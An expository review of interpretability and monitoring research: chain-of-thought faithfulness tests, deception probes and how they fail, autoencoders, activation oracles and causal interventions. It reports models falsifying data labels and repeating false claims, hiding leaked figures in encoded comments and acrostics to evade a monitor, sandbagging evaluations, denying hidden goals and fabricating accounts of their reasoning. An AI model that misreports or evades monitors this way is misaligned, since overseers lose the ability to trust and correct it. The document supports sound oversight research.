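*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test of whether models can recognise their own illogical reasoning. The researchers asked each model, in a separate chat, to judge its own solutions to hard problems, some of which it had solved using blatantly illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, flagged a step in all 13 solutions where a person had confirmed such an error. The researchers take results like this to suggest that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors. However, Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions. Flagging solutions at random at that rate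 would catch all 13 about once in 80 attempts, so Claude was probably detecting something, but a flag on any one solution is weak evidence of an error. Even if Claude recognised an error on rereading, it may not have recognised it while writing.

A model can also answer follow-up questions with a second false statement. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, states that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In answer to some follow-up questions, it repeated false claims to a human or withheld corrections. Apollo could compare these answers with a record of what the model had done. Without such a record, an evaluator can mistake two matching statements from the same model for confirmation when both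 come from the same error.

The wording of a question can also influence the answer. A model asked "Did the professor's note affect you?" may accept the suggested explanation, while a model asked "How did you get B?" may describe a textbook method. A careful tester would ask in several ways, and would sometimes ask about a note that was not in the prompt. If the model reports that this note influenced it too, its other reports of influence are weaker evidence.

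Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) checks self-reports against a known answer more directly, though this requires access to the model's internals. The experimenter injects a concept into the model's activations and tests whether the model can report it. Anthropic's interpretability publication, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes the results as evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states.

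Two rates determine how informative such a report is: how often the model detects an injected concept, and how often it reports one when none was injected. If the rates were 30% and 2%, a report would multiply the odds that a concept was present by 15, while silence would reduce them by only about 30%. A report from this model would therefore be much stronger evidence than silence. Even a model that reliably detects injected concepts might be unable to explain its own decisions, because noticing a concept doesn't require knowing what the concept caused.

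### How much the text is worth

These results support two different attitudes to stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues emphasise how often it omits or misdescribes the real causes of an answer, and they object to treating it as an explanation without further checks. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, instead examines whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and concludes from its experiments that it might. METR regards consistent faithfulness as a very high bar that may not be needed for most safety analyses, and prefers to think of the text as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning.

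The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues also want developers to keep using stated reasoning for monitoring. Its usefulness for monitoring depends on whether the task forces the model to write its reasoning out. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything down, so it can easily leave that out of its stated reasoning, but it may need the text to carry out a long plan.

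Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, describe a task where extended reasoning helps. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and a player tests them and then guesses which one is biased. Without extended reasoning, the button GPT-5 chose after 15 tests had on average a 52% probability of being the biased one, given the results it had seen. With extended reasoning, the average was 80%. Text that helps this much is worth reading, but text can be useful without describing the computation, as in the example of the list of Catalan numbers.

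METR's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and there are now fewer of these. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI also measured how much an observer could learn from Astra's text. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as a monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done. Some of these were hint tests, in which the monitor had to say whether a planted change had influenced the answer. Others asked which steps Astra had taken, or whether it had cheated on a programming task. The main score depends on two rates:

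score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that raises the alarm every time gets zero, and so does one that never does.

Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer texts of similar length, the gap largely closed on several tests, but not on a test with health queries. On that test, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted change more often than its predecessor's had, an improvement that an investigator would have missed by reading only the reasoning.

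Monitors that could see only a model's actions and final answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Astra hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. The monitor caught Astra more often because Astra was worse at hiding the leak, and OpenAI states that Astra was no less inclined to hide it.

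Astra can also control what it writes. When told to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, which supports METR's view for tasks that are too hard to do without writing out the reasoning. But because the range of such tasks is shrinking, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

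Models that recognise tests make the evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for this recognition in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, a judge linked the model's internal recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures include recognition whether or not the model mentioned it. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. The same uncertainty affects hint tests, which often look artificial. A model might mention planted clues because it recognises the exercise, but leave out similar influences in ordinary work.

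A failed test can expose a mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and its processing. But even a model that behaves the same way everywhere can pass despite a mismatch, because the tester may not have varied the actual cause. Varying the professor's suggestion, for example, doesn't show whether the order of the options affects the answer. Some features may matter only in combination, and a prompt with 30 features has 435 possible pairs. Other causes aren't in the prompt at all. Haiku's addition routes were part of the model itself, so no planted hint would have revealed them.

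## Reading internal states with probes and with translations into words

Lindsey and colleagues had to look at Haiku's activations to find the two routes it used to add 36 and 59. A researcher looking for a belief or a motive also has to interpret activations, which are thousands of numbers for every token. She can decide in advance what to look for and train a small classifier to detect it, or she can use a method that turns the numbers into words. Both approaches give her a reading, which is a description of the model's internal state that may be wrong.

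### How a linear probe works

Suppose the investigator wants to know whether a model takes a statement to be true. She writes several hundred statements, half of them true and half false, and runs each through the model. For each one she records the activation at a chosen layer and token, so every statement becomes a list of numbers h with a label, 1 for true and 0 for false. She then trains a probe on these pairs. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant b, and it computes

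score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

where p is the probability that the probe gives to "true". Training adjusts the weights until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Together the weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

Suppose each activation has only three numbers, the weights are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and b is −1. The activation (0.5, −1, 2) gets a score of 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 1 = 1, so p is 0.73. The activation (1, 0.5, −0.5) gets a score of −0.05, so p is 0.49. The probe classes only the first statement as true if the investigator sets the threshold at 0.7, but both if she sets it at 0.4. A lower threshold catches more true statements but also produces more false alarms.

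Because the results depend on the threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe ranks these pairs in the wrong order more often than not.

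### Decodable and used

A successful probe shows that the property is decodable, meaning that the activations contain enough information to tell the labels apart, but the model may not use that information. For example, a probe could probably detect "this sum needs a carry" in Haiku's activations, even though the traced routes contain no carrying. An investigator who took the probe's success as evidence of how Haiku adds would confirm Haiku's false account of its method.

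A powerful probe can also mislead, because it may compute the property itself. A classifier with several layers could pick up the two digits and learn to work out the carry from them. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) points to a remedy that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, the control task. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, such as 1 for "dog" and 0 for "chair", and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. If a probe gets 95% on the real task and 92% on the control task, its accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents the property. If it gets 95% and 55%, the activations probably contain the property in a form that a simple classifier can pick up. To find out whether the model uses the property, the researcher still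 has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

A failed probe is also weak evidence, because it may have been applied in the wrong place. Dimofte and colleagues trained probes to predict which of four moves a model would choose next as it reasoned through a maze. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe was right 80% of the time at tokens chosen with the Jacobian lens, a tool described below, and 61% of the time at random tokens. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figures were 50% and 32%. Someone who tested only random tokens in the Qwen model might have concluded that it hardly represented its next move.

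### Probes for deception

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and insert it as the model's reply, once after an instruction to "pretend you are an honest person" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". Because the reply is identical, the probe can separate the two cases only by how the instruction changed the activations. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe never sees the point at which the statement becomes clearly true or false. To score a new reply, they average the probe's scores over its tokens.

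Although it was trained on so little, the probe transferred surprisingly well, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. But it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later researchers found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. One explanation is that the probes had learned to separate recalling facts from other kinds of writing.

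Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. The average AUROC was 0.689. On a set where the model came under pressure to lie about facts, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually scored an honest reply as more deceptive than a deceptive one. They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the two instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The best single pair of instructions raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each set gave 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the researchers chose the pairs after seeing the results.

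Probes trained and tested on the same set did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So within each of those nine sets, something in the activations separates honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly. The probes may partly be detecting quirks of how each set was put together. But if they are detecting deception, the direction that marks one kind doesn't reliably mark the others. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should train a probe for the particular kind of deception they are worried about.

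### What else a probe might be tracking

A more basic objection to truth probes is that they may track something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early probes, found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways, and argued that such methods would be unlikely to succeed even if language models do have beliefs. If some other property matches truth on every training example, a probe that tracks this property fits the training data exactly as well as one that tracks truth. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also widely believed, often repeated, and what a helpful assistant would say.

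von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such properties in eight earlier probes. They had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected both the character's answer and the ordinary assistant's answer to the same questions. Most of the probes did reasonably well when each answer followed the instruction that had produced it. But a probe could have managed this by recognising the instruction and ignoring the answer. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe built to Goldowsky-Dill's recipe then fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A probe from *Did you lie?* (2026), which reads the model's activations as it answers that question, fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

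The probes partly tracked obedience. In one test, the model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.5, most of them far below, so they usually ranked the false answer as more truthful. This fits their training data, in which the honest reply was also the one that did what developers want.

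The researchers then trained a new probe partly on questions where the instruction demanded a false answer, so that obedient answers were no longer always true. It scored 1.0 on the brackets test and 0.976 on the characters' answers. That is a big improvement, but this kind of training only removes confusions that somebody has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe from *Did you lie?* was nearly perfect on all three tests for known confusions but scored only 0.171 on the characters' answers. Something else must have caused the low score, and nobody has yet identified it.

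A truth probe can score near zero even when the model still represents the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an experiment in which truth probes trained only on compliant conversations scored near zero at the final layer, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive ones scored 1.0 at the same layer, so the information was still there. An investigator who knew to reverse the first probes' output could learn a lot from it, but on a new model she has no labels to show her that it needs reversing.

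Role-play also raises the question of whose belief the probe should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say. On that definition, a probe that detects the flat-earther's belief instead of the assistant's has failed. Someone who thinks a model takes on the beliefs of its character could say the probe was working properly. The same ambiguity would arise if a developer told a model it was in a simulation and a probe then suggested that the model believed this.

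### Larger probes and hidden goals

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, responded to the weaknesses of earlier probes by training a larger classifier on much more varied data. They look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. Their training set contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and the researchers could label almost all of them without knowing anything about the model's beliefs. In some, for example, a tool returns a result and the assistant misreports it. To test a new reply, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", run the probe once with "Yes" inserted as the model's answer and once with "No", and take the difference between the two scores.

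One of their experiments added a probe to a hint test. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, and supplied an answer key that sometimes made it switch. They discarded replies that mentioned the key, and removed the stated reasoning from the rest. For Qwen3.5 models with at least nine billion parameters, the probe almost perfectly separated the answers that had switched from those that hadn't. So did a much simpler measure, the relative probability that the model gave to admitting or denying the key's influence when asked.

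The added question makes these results harder to interpret because it lets the model reread its answer and compare it with the key. What the model represents on rereading may differ from what it represented while answering. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about follow-up questions in general in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

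Hidden goals are a harder test because two models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known hidden trait. Each had a secret goal and denied it when asked. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for another two, and 0.63 for one whose hidden goal involved mathematics. *Did you lie?* had found probes ineffective in this setting, so the larger probes are progress. However, the simple measure based on the model's own answer did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probes' 0.908.

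One organism steered customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only when its instructions described the customer as an enterprise client. In that setting the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones. When the instructions described a free user, it caught 2% of the false denials. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal, and they give a similar explanation for the mathematics organism. They have some separate evidence for the mathematics organism, because the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. *Did you lie?* also warns that model organisms may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. These explanations are plausible, but if they were used every time a probe missed a lie, no result could count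 against a probe.

Even with a 94% detection rate, the probe would be hard to use in practice if lies were rare. If one denial in a thousand were false, a million denials would include 1,000 false ones, and the probe would catch 940 of them. It would also flag about 20,000 honest denials, so fewer than one in twenty of the flagged denials would be false.

All these probes are designed to detect falsehood, but a model can mislead without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceived with statements that were misleading but not false. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude such statements from their definition. A probe for falsehood is therefore little help when an investigator suspects that each sentence of a model's reasoning is accurate but the real reason is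 missing.

### Features without labels

A probe can find only what its trainer thought to label. Sparse autoencoders look for patterns in activations without being told what to find. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain the idea. An autoencoder turns its input into an internal code and then rebuilds the input from that code. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary that it learns during training:

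h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with nearly every f equal to zero

Each direction d is a feature, and f is how strongly it is active. Many features seem to correspond to recognisable things, such as a person, a grammatical pattern or an unsafe behaviour.

Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, whether or not anyone can make sense of them. After training, a person or another model labels each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Šekrst and Geld point out that this method can't distinguish what a feature responds to from what tends to accompany it. For example, a feature whose strongest examples are all apologies in customer-service emails might be labelled "apology" when it responds to the customer-service tone, in which case it will stay inactive when someone apologises in a novel. The dictionary can also lack a feature for the concept that the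 investigator cares about, and such gaps are difficult to predict.

### Translating activations into sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use English in place of a dictionary. An NLA has two parts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation at the point where it would normally receive a word, together with a request to describe it, and writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor reads these snippets and tries to rebuild the activation. It never sees the original text or the original activation. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original by reducing the loss

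L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the verbalizer's description of h, R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt, and the double bars mean the distance between the two lists of numbers. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, earning a higher reward for descriptions from which the reconstructor does well.

To report how well this works, the researchers compare the loss with V, the loss from always guessing the average activation:

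fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / V

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction explained is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so a few sentences capture most of the variation in an activation but lose between a fifth and two-fifths of it. Each NLA also covers only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

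The loss can be low even when the sentences are false. For example, a verbalizer could write "dog" whenever the activation is about cats, and "cat" whenever it is about dogs. The reconstructor trains alongside it, so it would learn to interpret "dog" as cats. It would rebuild the activations just as well as before, and the loss would be the same. The argument works for any reversible recoding of the descriptions. Šekrst and Geld conclude that a good reconstruction shows that a description is sufficient to identify an activation, but not that the description is accurate.

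The descriptions are readable because of how training starts. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list the features a language model would use to predict what came next, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about". They trained both parts of the NLA on these summaries before the main training began, which brought the fraction explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to its initial style. In early experiments without this start, some NLAs drifted into garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. An NLA's descriptions therefore begin as one model's guesses about what another is thinking. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which NLAs with different starting points became about equally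 good at reconstruction, but their descriptions were not equally plausible, as the example of cats and dogs would suggest.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the verbalizer's wording contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information is mostly in the meaning of the text. These tests wouldn't expose a consistent falsehood, however. If the verbalizer always wrote "cat" when the internal state represented dogs, the reconstructor could learn to map both "cat" and its paraphrase "feline" to dogs.

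Another objection is that a verbalizer may only be recovering the text that the model has just read, which the investigator already has. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good test of this. The test used three fine-tuned versions of each original model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. When the researchers applied the original model's verbalizer to all three versions as they processed identical text, it gave three different answers, so the differences must have come from the activations.

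### How often the sentences are wrong

NLA descriptions frequently contain invented details. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as a likely ending for the next line. The model did end the line that way, and steering it with an edited description could change the rhyme. But the descriptions also referred to a nonexistent earlier line about a verse "that's short and sweet".

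To measure such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on ordinary texts and had another model check each claim in its descriptions against the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, a description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. The researchers therefore look for themes and repeated claims in NLA descriptions, and distrust isolated details.

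The reconstructor helps a little in spotting errors. Deleting a false claim from the description should harm the reconstruction less than deleting a true one. On average it did, but the results were too noisy for the test to be much use in judging any single claim. False claims related to the text also helped the reconstructor more than unrelated ones, so the reward can favour false claims that are relevant.

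Lek and colleagues found even higher error rates in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. For example, one passage said the performer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description offered three other names, including "Tracy Ellzell", which is wrong but shares an ending with "Grizzell" that may have helped the reconstructor. The descriptions were still informative. A model that saw only a description could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can contain enough clues to identify a passage while getting most of its details wrong. The error rates may also slightly overstate how often NLAs are wrong, because the preceding text might not support a correct description of what the model was about to write.

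When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Anthropic found a flat rate, but the models, judges and definitions of an error also differed, so it isn't clear which pattern is typical. Lek and colleagues suggest that the problem arises partly because the usual reward doesn't count some true information. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly narrows this to left or right. The average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward for the correct description. Their alternative rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations. It slowed the growth in errors and kept most of the gain in usefulness, but it doesn't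 directly reward truth either.

All of these error rates are for claims about the text. Nobody has a comparable rate for claims about what the model is thinking, because there is nothing to check them against. A reader can check whether a passage mentions a king by reading it, but she has no such way to check whether the model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked readings of evaluation awareness indirectly, by making situations more or less like tests, but this shows only that the readings move in the right direction.

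The same error rates and rules of thumb may not apply to claims about thinking. The verbalizer is a language model and, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. Suppose an activation represents an engineer, an affair and a threat to shut down an AI. A verbalizer might recognise this as the plot of a typical safety test and write that the model suspects it is being tested, even if the model had made no such connection. It might also do this at every token, and the repetition would make the false claim look more reliable.

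### Asking questions of an activation, and reading off words

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers, often because the original prompt contained them. Being able to ask specific questions makes an oracle more convenient than an NLA, whose description may not mention what the investigator wants to know. But the question also gives the oracle material for a false answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, confidently invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Their training method was basic, and better oracles may be more consistent. Still, an unprompted statement that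 the model thinks its user is Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" to a question that already suggests it.

The Jacobian lens needs neither labels nor a second language model. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words an activation disposes the model to produce, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If raising one number at layer 15 by 0.01 raises a number at the final layer by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. The researchers average these tables over many texts and positions, and use the result to translate an activation into the terms of the final layer, where the model normally chooses its next token:

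word probabilities = softmax(W J h)

Here h is the activation, J is the average table for its layer, W is what the model itself uses to convert final activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and often gives unintelligible results at early layers.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the averaging causes errors because some positions contribute very noisy sensitivities. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It also filters out words that appear where they don't belong.

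A lens can also miss what a probe finds. In the maze experiments, Dimofte and colleagues used the Jacobian lens alone to predict the model's next move. It was right 27% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 33% for the Qwen model, while the linear probe was right 80% and 50% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The lens was good at showing where in the reasoning the model represented directions, but poor at showing which direction it would take. Both the lens and the NLA may also miss processing that the model has no words for. The routes Haiku uses to add numbers could be an example, since Haiku didn't mention them when it explained its answer.

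| Method | What it outputs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one property chosen in advance | Tracks something that coincided with the property in the training data, such as obedience |
| Sparse autoencoder | A short list of active features, which people or models then label | The label fits the strongest examples and fails elsewhere, or the dictionary lacks the concept |
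| Natural language autoencoder | A few snippets of text about one activation | Gets the theme right and invents the details |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question about an activation | Builds a false answer around the question, or changes its answer when the wording changes |
| Jacobian lens | Probabilities for the words the model is disposed to produce | Lists irrelevant words, or misses information that a probe can decode |

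## Changing the internals to see whether a reading matters

A probe can detect that a sum needs a carry even in a model that never carries. To find out whether a model uses what a reading describes, an investigator has to predict how the output should change if the reading is right, then alter the activations and let the model finish. She needs a specific prediction because damaging almost any part of a model will change its output somehow. If she suppresses a pattern labelled "Texas" and the model names the capital of another state instead of Austin, the result supports the label, but she would learn little from gibberish.

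### Ablation, patching and steering

In ablation, an investigator removes part of a model's internal activity during a run. She sets a component's activation to zero or to its average value, or removes a single direction from it. If v is a direction of length 1 and h is the activation, she replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which leaves nothing along v. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have depended on what she removed.

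Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component. She then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

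Makelov and colleagues also describe a toy network that is small enough to patch by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so it always returns x. For an input of 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose the investigator runs the network on 1 and patches in one value at a time from the run on 5:

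- Patching the first value gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1.
- Patching the second gives (1, 0, 1), and the output is still 1.
- Patching the third gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5.

Only the third value carries the input to the output. A probe could read x perfectly from the first value, even though that value has no effect on the output.

Steering adds a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. Nothing happens if α is too small, and the model produces nonsense if it is too large. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of adding a random direction at the same strength.

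### Comparing a model with an algorithm

Patching can also test a whole procedure, such as the one a model claims to have followed. Causal abstraction treats both the network and a proposed algorithm as systems of causally linked variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory. The investigator maps each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, then makes the same swap, called an interchange intervention, in both systems and compares the results.

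In schoolbook addition, for example, 31 + 42 has a carry of 0 and gives 73, while 36 + 59 has a carry of 1. If the investigator puts the second sum's carry into the first, the tens digit becomes 3 + 4 + 1 and the algorithm answers 83. She then runs the model on 31 + 42, but replaces the activations that she thinks hold the carry with those from its run on 36 + 59. If the model also answers 83, it agrees with the algorithm on this swap. In a model that adds only by the routes found in Haiku, she should find no activations that reliably act as the carry. The swap is therefore a much more direct test of "I carried the 1" than a probe for carrying.

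The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested

A network can answer every input correctly and still score below 100% on this measure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right answer for all four of its possible inputs but has an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. The algorithm has two internal variables and there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network disagrees with the algorithm on six of them, which no test of its ordinary answers could have revealed.

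Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that when accuracy reaches 100%, the algorithm faithfully explains how the network behaves under the swaps tested. They add that this is uncommon in practice, and report accuracy of around 85% on a simple reasoning task for Alpaca, the language model studied in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023).

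The score also depends on the mapping between the algorithm and the network. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers use distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction along which swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. But because DAS searches for directions that pass the test, it may find one that the model doesn't normally use. The test becomes trivial if the mapping is flexible enough. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites a result that sufficiently flexible mappings can match any network to any algorithm.

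### Attribution graphs

Causal abstraction needs a proposed algorithm to test, and attribution graphs help researchers come up with one. Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to find Haiku's addition routes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs.

The researchers first train a replacement model. Neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the replacement reproduces their combined output using features, only a few of which are active at a time. It keeps the original model's attention steps. Haiku's replacement had 30 million features. The best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although the researchers had left out prompts on which the original was very confident.

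To study one prompt, they therefore correct the replacement by adding an error term wherever its output differs from the original's and holding its attention patterns to the original's. The corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error terms.

The graph shows how the tokens, active features and error terms influence one another and the output. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

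Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is the weight between them. The connections into a feature add up to its total input. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and sacrifices about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group related features by hand.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph suggested that Haiku first inferred Texas from Dallas, and then combined Texas with "capital" to reach Austin. The graph describes the replacement model, and Haiku might work differently, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the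 California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects.

Some of this agreement doesn't confirm the graph, because the intervention method holds activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees that some effects match. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between how strongly one feature influenced another in the graph and how much removing the first affected the second in the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

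The graphs help with only about a quarter of prompts, partly because the method takes the attention patterns as given and so can't explain why the model attended to one part of the text and not another. When Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced its answer to the "B" in the question but didn't show how it had recognised 1945 as correct. This is a particular problem for checking stated reasoning, because hint tests often use multiple-choice questions and a graph may miss the step at which a hint takes effect.

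### Three pieces of written mathematics

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare Haiku's written working on three problems with its internal computation. The two matched on the first, the earlier problem involving the square root of 64.

The second was the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku could not compute. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph suggested that it had guessed, though the researchers could not rule out some computation their method had missed, such as a bias towards digits that are common in cosines. The statement about the calculator was false either way, and a reader could have rejected it without any white-box evidence.

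The third problem asked Haiku to multiply this cosine by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and reached an answer of 4. According to the graph, it had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. The actual cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a rough check would not have made a reader suspicious.

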